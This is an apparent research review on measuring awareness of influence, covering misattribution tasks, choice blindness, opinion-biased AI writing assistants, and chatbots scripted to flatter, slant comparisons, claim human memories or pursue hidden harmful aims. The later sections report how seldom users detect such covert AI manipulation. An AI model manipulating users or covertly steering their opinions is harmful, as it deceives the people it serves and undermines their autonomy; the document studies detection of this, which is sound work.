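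But this doesn't show that they remembered being influenced. When the effect is weaker, fewer ratings agree with the picture, and people could have noticed that instead. Bar-Anan and Nosek recognised that participants might have inferred the influence this way, perhaps right after each rating.

Payne, Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Intention invention and the affect misattribution procedure*, argued that people had invented the intention to explain their answers. They supported this with three experiments:

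- In the first, people with larger effects were more likely to say that they had rated the pictures on purpose, and also more likely to say that the pictures had influenced them against their will.
- In the second, the researchers told some people to rate the pictures and others to rate the characters. The two instructions produced systematically different effects.
- In the third, people could "pass" whenever they felt that the picture was influencing them. This option did not reduce the effect.

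Payne and colleagues called the two kinds of report in the first experiment incoherent. The reports would be incoherent if they concerned a single rating, but in a long task someone might rate some pictures deliberately and try to ignore others. The second experiment makes it unlikely that most people normally rate the pictures, though a minority could still do so. The third is the most relevant to awareness, because people who recognised the influence in time could have passed, which would have removed those ratings from the results.

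In their reply, *Misattribution of Claims*, Bar-Anan and Nosek objected that they had never chosen between the two explanations. They said they preferred illusory intention, partly because it would let researchers keep using the task as an indirect measure of attitudes. Both sides therefore accepted that a sincere report of having done something on purpose could be wrong.

In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson had argued more broadly that people have little direct access to many of the mental processes behind their behaviour. Their evidence was people's inaccurate explanations of their own behaviour. They thought people often arrive at these explanations by considering what would plausibly cause such behaviour, as an onlooker might. A plausible cause is sometimes the real one, so a person can be right about an influence without having observed it.

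### Asking after every rating

A questionnaire at the end requires people to sum up dozens of quick judgments from memory. *Effects on the Affect Misattribution Procedure are strongly moderated by influence awareness* (Hughes, Cummins and Hussey, 2023) instead asked people after each rating whether the picture had influenced it. The picture's effect was much larger on ratings that people said it had influenced. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the task depends heavily on influence awareness, which would make it a poor measure of unconscious attitudes.

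They also failed to reproduce Payne's result with the pass option. According to FORRT's *Intention Invention and the Affect Misattribution Procedure*, a page that tracks replications of the study, they found significantly larger effects in the standard task than in a version that let people skip. This could be because people recognised some of the pictures' influence and skipped the ratings it affected. But skipping could also reduce the effect without such insight. Someone who is about to call a character pleasant, and remembers that the picture was pleasant too, may skip because the two agree. Skipping these ratings makes the effect smaller whether or not the picture caused the agreement.

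Asking immediately gives people less time to forget, but they still know both the picture and their answer when asked. How they have to respond also matters. In *Measuring Implicit Attitudes Toward Digital Health Technologies in Older Adults*, Vinnikova, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked 29 people aged 60 or over to press the "6" key within five seconds of each rating if the picture had influenced them, and otherwise to do nothing. Nobody pressed the key in any of the 90 trials. The researchers then gave another 27 people a simpler prompt that used the space bar, and reports of influence became common.

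When the researchers questioned 20 participants from the first group, the participants' explanations included trouble with the procedure and a lack of motivation. A researcher who had stopped after testing the first group might have concluded instead that the influence was entirely unconscious. The comparison between the groups is not a clean test of the prompt, because the researchers did not assign people to groups at random. The first group had much less education, and the pictures affected the second group's ratings more strongly.

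Kurdi, who had worked with Hughes and Hussey on the surveillance task, disagreed with their interpretation of the trial-by-trial reports. In 2024 Kurdi and other colleagues published seven experiments with 2,350 people. In one, some participants pressed the space bar only if the picture had influenced them, while others pressed it only if the picture hadn't.

| What people had to do | Said "influenced" when the rating matched the picture | Said "influenced" when it didn't match |
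|---|---|---|
| Press a key to report influence | 43% | 20% |
| Press a key to deny influence | 65% | 38% |

Making "influenced" the default answer raised the share of reports of influence by about 20 percentage points. Many answers therefore depended on which option took less effort. Whichever answer was the default, people were also more likely to report influence when their rating matched the picture, meaning that they called the symbol pleasant after a pleasant picture or unpleasant after an unpleasant one.

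Part of that difference may come from a habit of saying "yes" when two things seem to belong together. *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited* proposes that something similar happens in the ratings themselves, with people simplifying the task to "Is it pleasant, yes or no?" and taking the answer from the picture. In three experiments, small changes to the response options cancelled the usual effect once and reversed it twice. People who use the picture this way may never have the misplaced feeling that the original theory describes, so a question about their feelings might miss the influence.

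### How a matching answer can pass for awareness

The figures from Kurdi's first arrangement show how inference could produce the pattern that Hughes and colleagues found. Suppose the pictures have no influence, and 100 of a person's 200 ratings match them by chance. The person says "influenced" after 43 of the 100 matching ratings and 20 of the other 100. The picture then matches 68% of the 63 ratings the person calls influenced, but only 42% of the remaining 137. A researcher would see a large effect when the person reported influence and none in the usual direction when they didn't, even though the pictures had no influence on any of the ratings.

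Real influence makes inferred reports look even more accurate. If a picture decides a share *i* of someone's ratings, and the rest are random, then:

share of ratings that match = i + (1 − i) / 2

In one of Kurdi's experiments, people called the symbol pleasant 35 percentage points more often after pleasant pictures than after unpleasant ones. On this simple model *i* is 0.35, so 67.5% of ratings match the picture. Someone who reported influence after every match would have a hit rate of 100%, because every rating that the picture decided matches it. Their false-alarm rate would be 50%, because half of the ratings that the picture did not decide also match.

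The model also explains why reports can correlate with the effect across people. Someone whose ratings depend more on the pictures has more matches to notice, and so reports more influence. Bar-Anan and Nosek's correlations could arise this way even if nobody remembered the influence itself.

The same two errors can occur with an ordinary message. Suppose Anna and Ben read a leaflet in favour of a new bypass and then rate their support for it from 0 to 10. Anna gives it 8, as she would have done without the leaflet. Ben gives it 4, but would have given it 1 without the leaflet. Anna sees that her answer fits the leaflet and says it persuaded her, while Ben, who still opposes the bypass, says it made no difference. The leaflet changed only Ben's opinion. Ratings taken before and after reading would show that change, but not whether he had noticed it.

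### Separating memory from inference

One way to test for inference is to ask the same question of people who have nothing to remember. Kurdi and colleagues had 292 people do the task and judge after each rating whether the picture had influenced them. The participants then saw the pictures, symbols and answers from an earlier person's session and judged whether the pictures had influenced that person's answers.

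Participants reported influence on 48% of their own ratings and 57% of the other person's. In both cases, they reported it more often when the rating matched the picture. People who often reported influence on themselves also tended to report it for the other person (a correlation of 0.49). They could not remember what had happened in a stranger's mind, so the match must have been enough to produce the pattern.

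The correlation is weaker evidence, because people who simply favor the "influenced" key would press it often in both parts. A student's repeat of the experiment, with only 25 usable participants, found a correlation of 0.31 with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.63, which is compatible with both the original figure and no correlation.

Showing that inference is sufficient doesn't rule out some real insight. To test for it, researchers would need to have observers judge exactly the same ratings as the people who made them, then compare how well each group identified real influence. Researchers can't know for certain whether a picture decided a particular rating, but they can vary how often it does. Bar-Anan and Nosek's two display times would work, because matches are more likely to reflect real influence when the character appears only briefly. If participants report influence more often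 after those matches, but observers who know the display times do not, participants have some information that the observers lack.

Researchers can also ask people about an influence when awareness of it could not have affected their answer. In another experiment, Kurdi and colleagues showed pictures after people had made their ratings, and people still reported influence more often when the picture matched their rating. These reports cannot be memories of noticing the picture's effect while making the rating.

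Researchers can also keep the influence but remove the information people would use to infer it. Von Gunten (2016), in *Using ERPs to investigate valence processing in the affect misattribution procedure*, mentions an experiment by Gawronski and Ye that used the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. People usually don't know that familiarity has made a picture more appealing, so they can't easily tell whether their rating matches their feeling about it. Under ordinary conditions, the size of the pictures' effect on ratings was related to whether people reported rating the pictures on purpose. With mere exposure, the pictures still affected ratings, but that relationship disappeared.

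Gawronski and Ye got the same result when they drew attention away from the feature that caused the effect, for example by having people count young and old faces when the researchers were interested in race. This version is harder to interpret, because people who aren't thinking about race are also less likely to notice its influence as it happens. The familiarity experiment is more convincing. Together with the observer experiment, it makes inference the better explanation for most reports of influence in this task, though some participants may still rate the pictures on purpose and remember doing so.

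An inferred report can be correct, and it may be useful to an interviewer. But if observers who see only the message and the person's answer can judge the influence just as well, the person's report adds no evidence that the person noticed the influence.

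## Swapped choices, noticed at the time or reported afterwards

Choice-blindness experiments give people something more definite to notice than a picture's influence on a rating. Participants make a choice, and the researchers secretly replace the chosen option with the rejected one. The researchers know when each swap happened, so they can compare what participants say at that moment with what participants say later.

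### Fifteen pairs of faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. After six of the choices, the experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice while looking at it. In three of these cases, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face. The researchers left out two people who saw how the trick worked, so the results cover 354 swaps.

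The researchers counted a swap as noticed at the time if the participant showed any sign of noticing, such as saying that something had gone wrong with their choice. Participants noticed 46 swaps (13%) this way. Even among people who had unlimited time to choose and saw the less similar faces, the share was no higher than 27%. Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found that people explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected.

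Afterwards the researchers held a graded interview:

1. They asked what the participant thought of the experiment.
2. They asked whether anything about it had seemed odd.
3. They asked whether there had been anything strange about the photographs.
4. If the participant had shown no sign of noticing, they described an experiment with secretly swapped faces and asked whether the participant would have noticed.
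5. They revealed the truth and asked whether the participant had noticed anything like it.
6. Anyone who said yes looked through the photographs and picked out the ones that might have been swaps.

The researchers counted a late detection when a participant picked out a swapped photograph. If the participant also picked out genuine ones, they called the detection "possible" but still included it in the total. By this count, participants noticed 26% of the swaps, and about half of all detections came from the interview. If the interview had stopped after asking whether participants had noticed anything odd, it would have added only one detection.

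The total also depends on which swaps the researchers include. Someone who notices one swap starts looking for more, so Johansson and colleagues calculated the rates again without the trials after each participant's first detection. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, give these corrected rates as 8% at the time and 20% in total.

Some late detections may be genuine, but a participant who had noticed nothing could look through the photographs, see a face they would never have chosen, and conclude that it must have bothered them. Johansson and colleagues made the rule broad so that they wouldn't miss anyone who had noticed. A broad rule suits their claim that most swaps went unnoticed, but it makes 26% a poor estimate of how many people noticed.

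### People who missed the swaps thought they would notice

Among participants who had noticed none of the swaps, 84% said they would notice if someone swapped the faces in such an experiment. In earlier computer versions, the figure was about 87%. Many participants were surprised to learn what had happened, and some did not believe it at first.

Their prediction may be more reasonable than it looks. Johansson and colleagues thought that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them. Someone who hears about a swapping experiment is already thinking about swaps and may imagine being on guard, whereas participants were thinking about faces during the session.

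Asking people whether they would notice an influence therefore shows how confident they are, which can be very different from how often they notice. A shopper who says "I'd know if a salesman were steering me" may be right about a salesman they distrust and wrong about one they like. That confidence can also affect reports about the past, because people who believe they would have noticed an influence may take noticing nothing as proof that there was none.

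The hypothetical question also describes the trick before the researchers ask whether participants noticed it. People who have just said they would notice then have a reason to claim that they did. Few people seem to have done this, since the whole interview raised the total only to 26%.

### Noticing without saying so

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* concludes that people often notice swaps but hesitate to report them. It describes two experiments in which 64 people chose between pictures on a screen while the researchers measured their pupils, which widen with surprise or arousal. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them, and after learning the truth, participants identified swaps they had not mentioned at the time.

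However, a person's pupils could respond to an unexpected picture without the person realising what is wrong. The later identifications have the same weakness as the late detections in the original experiment. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports similarly ambiguous evidence from Argentina, where participants were less confident about altered answers even when they did not report the change.

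Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested whether people's trust in the experimenter affects choice blindness. Seventy-seven students chose between faces on a computer and explained their choices by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Nose". One button read "I chose the other card". After the first of three swaps, some students saw a fake error message, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He acted confidently with some of them and incompetently with others.

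Before the error, 11% to 15% of each group reported the swap. At the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly. Students pressed the button on fewer than 5% of unswapped choices, and this false-alarm rate was similar in all three groups.

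The incompetent researcher therefore did more than make students press the button more freely. The students may have checked the faces more carefully, or felt more comfortable contradicting someone who had already made a mistake. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, trust in the experimenter accounts for some of the silence in choice-blindness studies.

### Reversed answers to moral questions

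Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) extended the method to opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. Participants then turned back to the first page, read three of the statements aloud and explained their ratings. A hidden paper slip had come away from the page, so two of those statements now had the opposite meaning to the ones they had rated.

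| Statements | Noticed while explaining | Claimed afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

The figures are percentages of the reversed statements. The article's text gives 8% for reversed principles that people said only afterwards they had noticed. People noticed reversals more often when they had strong opinions, but they still missed 31% of them when their original rating was at either end of the scale.

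The researchers asked participants what they thought of the questionnaire, then whether anything had seemed strange, and finally showed them the trick and asked whether they had suspected anything like it. Anyone who claimed at any stage to have felt something was wrong had to point out the altered statements, and the researchers counted those as "retrospectively corrected". They acknowledged that the last question encourages exaggerated claims from people who don't want to admit having argued against their own opinion.

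Pointing out the statements does little to prevent this. People who know their own opinions can find the reversed statements once they have seen the trick, even if they noticed nothing earlier. The table separates the two kinds of detection, so readers can ignore the late claims if they don't trust them.

Participants who corrected a reversed answer on the spot usually thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, rather than suspecting a deception. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, found the same pattern when they altered 113 people's answers to a political survey before the 2010 Swedish election. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 53% of participants corrected at least one. Only one person suspected that someone had tampered with the answers, so a suspicion probe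 would have missed nearly everyone who had noticed something wrong.

### A long interview about the moment of choice

Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that people miss swaps because they answer "why did you choose this one?" by looking at the photograph in their hand, without recalling the choice. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, who could take as long as they liked to choose. They planned to give each student three swapped photographs. For two of them, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked for reasons. The experimenter kept the other face down while interviewing the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

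The interviewer asked the student to mentally return to the moment of choice, hear the experimenter's question again and picture the two faces. The student then described what they had looked at first, what they did next and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer asked "how" but never "why", and avoided suggesting anything about the faces. The student turned over the photograph only after these questions.

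| What counts as noticing | After the guided interview (25 swaps) | After the ordinary question (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of noticing when the student saw the photograph | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Also clear, immediate identification around the time the experimenter revealed the trick | 17 (68%) | 9 (19%) |
| Also all later identifications, including uncertain ones | 20 (80%) | 16 (33%) |

Petitmengin and colleagues report the last row as their main result, and conclude that the interview gives people access to their real experience of choosing. It helps their case that students didn't know beforehand which choice would lead to an interview, and didn't spend longer on those choices. The original photographs had also been out of sight for much longer when the students saw the swapped one, which should have made the swap harder to notice. The students must have kept some memory of the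 faces that the ordinary question failed to bring out.

But the interview could also have made students more likely to notice the swap. Recalling a face repeatedly strengthens the memory, and someone who has just described a woman's hair and eyes has a list of features to compare with the photograph. Half an hour of questions also gives students reason to think the choice is important. In the ordinary condition, students saw the wrong face after a couple of seconds and had no chance to rehearse the right one. To separate these effects, researchers could leave the photograph face down for just as long while students talk about something else, or have students only describe the face they chose.

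The late identifications are even less convincing. The interview made one choice stand out from the other 14, and Petitmengin and colleagues mention that a student might identify the swap as the time when the interviewer "asked me a lot of questions". The interviewer also knew about the swap. Because the protocol used guided interviews only for swapped choices, there is no false-alarm rate for the late identifications.

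The researchers argue that the interview did not make students generally more alert, because students noticed fewer of the later swaps in the ordinary condition. But the session ended whenever a student spotted a swap immediately, so the later trials included only students who had missed the earlier swaps or had not shown that they noticed them. The detection rate could therefore fall even if the interview did make students more alert.

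Students saw the swapped photograph after the interview, so the interview cannot have uncovered an earlier awareness of the swap. The interview helped them remember the original face, which changed what they noticed when they turned over the photograph. Both readings are therefore partly right, but the result doesn't show that the students explained their choices accurately. For example, a student can remember that the woman had blonde hair and still be wrong about having chosen her because of it.

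### Asking during the task or after it

Questions during a task can record what people notice before they are told what to look for, but they also interrupt people and give them a reason to start looking. Asking "Is this the face you chose?" after every choice would probably alert even people who had noticed nothing. Noticing one swap also gives people a reason to look for others. In an earlier computer experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants detected 32% of swaps overall, but only 20% when the researchers counted only the swaps up to each person's first detection. Johansson and colleagues relied on spontaneous remarks because they wanted to know what people notice when they have no reason to be on guard.

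A permanent button, like the one Marchant and colleagues used, doesn't interrupt anyone, but it does suggest that the wrong card might appear. Even so, students reported only about one swap in five. Flags that people can attach to chat messages involve the same trade-off. A mild warning may also have little effect. Marchant and colleagues describe a 2018 eyewitness experiment in which researchers warned people about possible errors either before or after they saw an altered result. The timing made no significant difference to how many people detected the change, though an earlier warning may have helped them detect it faster.

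Questions asked after the task cannot affect what people did during it, but they let people claim to have noticed swaps that they missed. A control group with no swaps would show how often people make such false claims, provided the group is also told about the trick before answering. Researchers can also randomly assign people to be questioned either during the task or only afterwards, to see whether the early questions changed what people did.

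## AI writing assistants whose bias most users did not report

In the choice-blindness experiments, researchers knew which photograph or answer they had swapped, but an AI writing assistant can influence people more gradually. It suggests how to continue a sentence, and if most of its suggestions favour one side of an issue, they may change what people write and then what they think. Researchers have tested this by steering assistants towards one side and asking users about the suggestions afterwards. Most users called the suggestions balanced, but this is weaker evidence that they didn't notice the bias than it seems.

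### An assistant that favoured one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others used an editor in which GPT-3, an early large language model, suggested a continuation about a second and a half after the writer paused. Writers could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or keep typing.

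As the hidden treatment, the researchers added an instruction to the text before sending it to the model. For half of the assisted writers, the instruction was to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad. Raters later judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of its endings for sentences the writer had begun.

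The assistant moved people's posts towards its side by an average of 0.29 on a scale from −1 (social media is bad for society) to 1 (it is good). In a five-sentence post, that is equivalent to about one and a half sentences changing from neutral to the assistant's side. Opinions moved less. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction.

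People who had used an assistant then rated several statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Two of them concerned awareness:

- "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced."
- "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument."

| Answer | Assistant supported the person's view | Assistant opposed the person's view |
|---|---|---|
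| Disagreed that the suggestions were reasonable and balanced | 10% | 30% |
| Agreed that the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument | 34% | about 20% |

Even when the assistant opposed their view, more than half of participants agreed that its suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Jakesch and colleagues concluded that they were often unaware of the model's opinion and its influence.

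They also asked people what they thought the study was about, and roughly 14% mentioned the effect of writing assistants on opinions. The researchers took this as evidence that people had not simply given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That argument holds up fairly well. If only those 14% had adjusted their answers, they would have had to move by about 1.6 standard deviations on average to produce the whole shift of 0.22. If another 14% had the same idea but didn't mention it, the two groups together would still have had to move by about 0.8 on average.

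### More topics, a list of arguments and a warning

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) extended this work with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some used an assistant that favoured testing, some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group had no help. People who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a five-point scale. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift.

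In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. People who used the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not move.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of people who received AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", the same phrase Jakesch and colleagues used in 2023. Dolan reports that most people also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

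In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in people's views. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that she had expected a warning to help, because most people in the first experiment had failed to recognise the bias. The warning's failure suggests that the assistant's influence may not depend on people being unaware of its bias. Perhaps the people who were warned still didn't see the bias in the suggestions they received, or they saw it and their views shifted anyway.

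The answers about balance from people warned in advance could help to decide between these explanations. These people resemble the participants in earlier experiments whom a confederate told the secret, except that they have no informant to protect. If the warning was clear and they believed it, the share who called the suggestions unbalanced would show roughly how often the question detects people who know about the bias. If most of them called the suggestions unbalanced and their opinions still shifted as much as everyone else's, knowing about the bias did not protect them.

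*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that people who recognised a chatbot's bias were influenced no less than people who did not. The researchers did not randomly assign who would notice the bias, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Warnings can work in other circumstances. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers warned some of 2,144 people that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The warning made the chatbot less persuasive. People may be more on guard when they learn that a tool favours their opponents than when they learn only that it is biased.

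### What "reasonable and balanced" measures

The statement that the suggestions were reasonable and balanced combines two judgments, so people who found them sensible but one-sided had no good way to answer. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant to write about social media. One had planned to write mostly about its benefits but accepted critical suggestions because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". This person had noticed the slant but might still have agreed with the statement.

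Asking about bias separately would not fully solve the problem. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people saw a more accurate AI fact-checker as less biased, and people who trusted AI less saw more bias. Answers about bias therefore partly reflect what people think of the system in general.

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) recorded the opinions of 1,000 people and then had them discuss an issue with an AI assistant that was randomly assigned a position. People found the assistant more trustworthy and competent when it shared their opinion. Some people in the 2023 experiment who called an opposing assistant unbalanced may likewise have been expressing disagreement.

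But general disapproval can't account for all of those answers. Among people whose view the assistant opposed, 30% disagreed that its suggestions were reasonable and balanced, while 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. So at least 15% objected to the suggestions without questioning the assistant's competence.

People whose view matched the assistant's also had less reason to suspect a bias. Someone writing about the harms of social media expects an autocomplete tool to continue in the same direction. Early versions of the 2023 assistant followed writers who argued strongly for one side, and the researchers had to add a second hidden instruction to stop this. Writers who already agreed with the assistant might have seen much the same suggestions without any instructions. The 10% figure may partly reflect that they couldn't tell whether the assistant was biased or just following their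 argument.

The control group had no assistant to rate, so nobody knows how many people would have called an unbiased assistant unbalanced. If 5% would have, most of the 30% probably noticed something real, but if 25% would have, the question detected very little. Without that false-alarm rate and a hit rate, researchers cannot correct the reported figure to estimate how many people noticed.

A group with a neutral assistant would show how often people report bias when there is none. Fisher and colleagues included such a group in an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. But on topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction. Researchers therefore need to check that a neutral assistant's suggestions are neutral before counting every report of bias as a false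 alarm.

The small number of objections is still striking despite these problems. The statement mentioned balance explicitly, and people had time to notice the slant. When Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 of the 2023 sessions, they found that suggestions were on screen for almost two of the roughly four minutes people spent writing. Some may have agreed with the statement out of habit. The results show that most users did not object to a strongly biased assistant, but they do not show how many had noticed the bias.

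### Whether people could recognise their own change

The statement about influence also combines effects on a person's argument with effects on their opinion. Someone who borrowed an example from the assistant could truthfully say that it had inspired their argument, even if their opinion had not changed. People might also disagree with the statement because they had written every sentence themselves, even though their opinion had shifted.

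Many of those who denied any influence may have been right, at least about their opinions. The share who said social media was good for society rose from 35% to 45%, which required only 10 in every 100 people to change their answer. The number whose opinions shifted could be much higher, because some may have become more favorable without going as far as saying it was good, and others may have shifted the opposite way. But an average shift doesn't show that everyone's opinion changed, so researchers can't treat every denial as a failure to notice. Denials about the argument were probably wrong more often, because the posts changed more than the opinions did.

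People who reported influence may have inferred it from having pressed a key to accept the assistant's words, without noticing any change in their thinking. People who agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions, which could explain why they reported influence more often (34% against about 20%).

People may deny being influenced because they rejected some of the suggestions, as one of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees did. But a rejected suggestion can still have an effect. Other interviewees wrote counterarguments to suggestions they disliked, so the assistant still affected what they discussed. In the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, opinions moved even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggested words, so those people would often have been wrong to conclude that the assistant hadn't influenced them.

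People may also misremember what they thought beforehand. Jakesch and colleagues asked about earlier opinions only at the end of the study, so that people wouldn't feel committed to an answer before writing. The assistant had also shifted these recollections, by 0.14 standard deviations. Random assignment should have made the groups' real earlier opinions about equal, so people seem to have adjusted their memories towards their new opinions. The recollections moved about two thirds as far as the opinions, so someone comparing the two would see little change and could sincerely deny being influenced.

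This also makes the comparison between supportive and opposing assistants less reliable, because the researchers used the recollections to decide whose view the assistant had supported. If the assistant changed someone's opinion and they misremembered having always held the new one, the researchers would have counted them as having agreed from the start. Williams-Ceci and colleagues avoided this problem by recording opinions weeks earlier.

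A longer interview can reveal more. Bhat and colleagues replayed each writer's session, pausing when suggestions appeared to ask what the writer had been thinking. At least four of the 19 writers described being led away from what they had planned to write. One said, "I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance", but added that they had been fine with it. The researchers still conclude that writers did not notice the AI's influence. That conclusion may be compatible with these accounts, because the writers may have made the connection only during the replay, as with the late detections in choice-blindness experiments.

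Jakesch and colleagues suggest that the influence was partly subconscious, and give the low awareness figures as one reason. But people can consciously consider an argument and accept it without realising that the assistant rarely offers arguments for the other side. One of the 19 interviewees said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own, so that person knew the ideas came from the assistant. Writers couldn't see which ideas the assistant had left out, but that is different from being influenced by something they never noticed.

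### Questions that separate noticing from guessing

A short funnel could separate these possibilities. The questions would come after the opinion survey, each on its own page with no way back:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. How would you describe the assistant's suggestions?
3. Taken together, did the suggestions mostly say that social media is good for society, mostly say that it is bad, say both about equally, or follow whatever you were writing? You can also answer "I didn't notice".
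4. When did you first think so: while you were writing, or when you read the last question?
5. Setting aside which side they took, how accurate and well written were the suggestions?
6. What did you plan to say before you saw any suggestions? Is there anything in your post that you would not have written without them? Please mark it.
7. Has your opinion of social media changed since you started writing? If so, what changed it, and what makes you think so?

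The third question avoids the word "balanced" and lets people say that the assistant simply followed them. It also has a correct answer, because the researchers know which side they chose. Suppose that, among people who already thought social media was harmful, 45% of those with the favourable assistant correctly say that it favoured social media. If 15% of those with the critical assistant give the same answer, they are wrong, and their answers give a rough idea of how often people guess. If the remaining people in the first group guess at the same rate, about 35% of that group really recognised the bias:

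(0.45 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.35

A neutral assistant would give a better estimate of how often people guessed, because people who used the critical assistant had seen evidence against the answer they gave. The comparison also has to be between people who held the same opinion beforehand, since people may assume that an assistant they dislike was arguing against them.

Answers to the last two questions are harder to check, but researchers can compare the passages people mark with a log of the suggestions, and the changes people report with opinions recorded weeks earlier. To find out whether writers know more than an onlooker could infer, researchers can show someone else the post and the suggestions and ask that person to do the same marking.

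## Chatbot experiments that asked people whether they noticed manipulation

A writing assistant influences people through suggestions for their own text, whereas a chatbot can flatter, pressure or mislead them over many messages. To find out whether people noticed, researchers can ask about one message or the whole conversation, during the conversation or afterwards, and before or after revealing what the chatbot was doing. Recent experiments differ in these choices, which makes it possible to see what each kind of question detects.

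### Flagging suspicious messages

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, gave 150 people in the United States two tasks to do with a chatbot. They planned a week in Paris, then researched the pros and cons of social media for a presentation at work. The chatbot sent each person 28 messages, and the researchers had scripted ten of them to contain a "dark pattern", a trick that steers people against their own interests. Each task included one example of each of these:

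- flattering the user
- describing one option much more warmly than its rival
- claiming to have human memories or sensations
- slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised
- encouraging something harmful, such as showing clients' names in the presentation

People could click a flag icon on any message they thought contained a dark pattern. Of the 150 people, 120 flagged none of the ten scripted messages, and on average people flagged about 6% of them.

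Four groups of participants had help. Two read a briefing on the five dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. The other two had a cartoon dog beside the chat that barked when a separate AI system detected a dark pattern. The dog named the suspected pattern and asked the person to think again. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

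| Group (30 people each) | Scripted dark patterns flagged | Chatbot's recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The last group shows that flags can badly understate what people know. The dog barked at about nine of the ten scripted dark patterns, and people had to respond to each warning in writing, yet they flagged fewer than 1% of those messages. Some may have disagreed with the dog, which also barked at about four of the 18 neutral messages. But many probably saw no reason to flag a message that already had a warning.

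People who had no help had not been briefed on the five patterns, so they might notice that the chatbot had praised their taste and simply think it was being polite. The two groups that read the briefing flagged almost three times as many dark patterns as the group without help, although the differences between the five groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

Most of the scripted messages did contain something to notice. Two researchers independently read a sample of 150 messages without knowing which were scripted. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 scripted messages and in 2 of the 99 neutral ones. The article doesn't report how often participants flagged neutral messages, so it's unclear whether the briefing helped them recognise dark patterns or made them quicker to flag anything.

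After both tasks, participants rated how present dark patterns had been, from 1 (very absent) to 7 (very present). The group averages ranged from 3.1 to 3.6, with no significant differences. The right answer is unclear because 18 of the 28 messages were meant to be harmless, so someone who spotted every dark pattern could reasonably have chosen a number near the middle.

People don't often accuse a chatbot of manipulation directly. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative, and from then on labels marked its manipulative replies. These 238 people sent 1,927 messages, including those before the notice. They disputed what the chatbot had said in 28% of the messages, but questioned its motives or told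 it to stop manipulating them in only 4.6%. Searching the transcripts for accusations would therefore miss many people who had been told about the manipulation.

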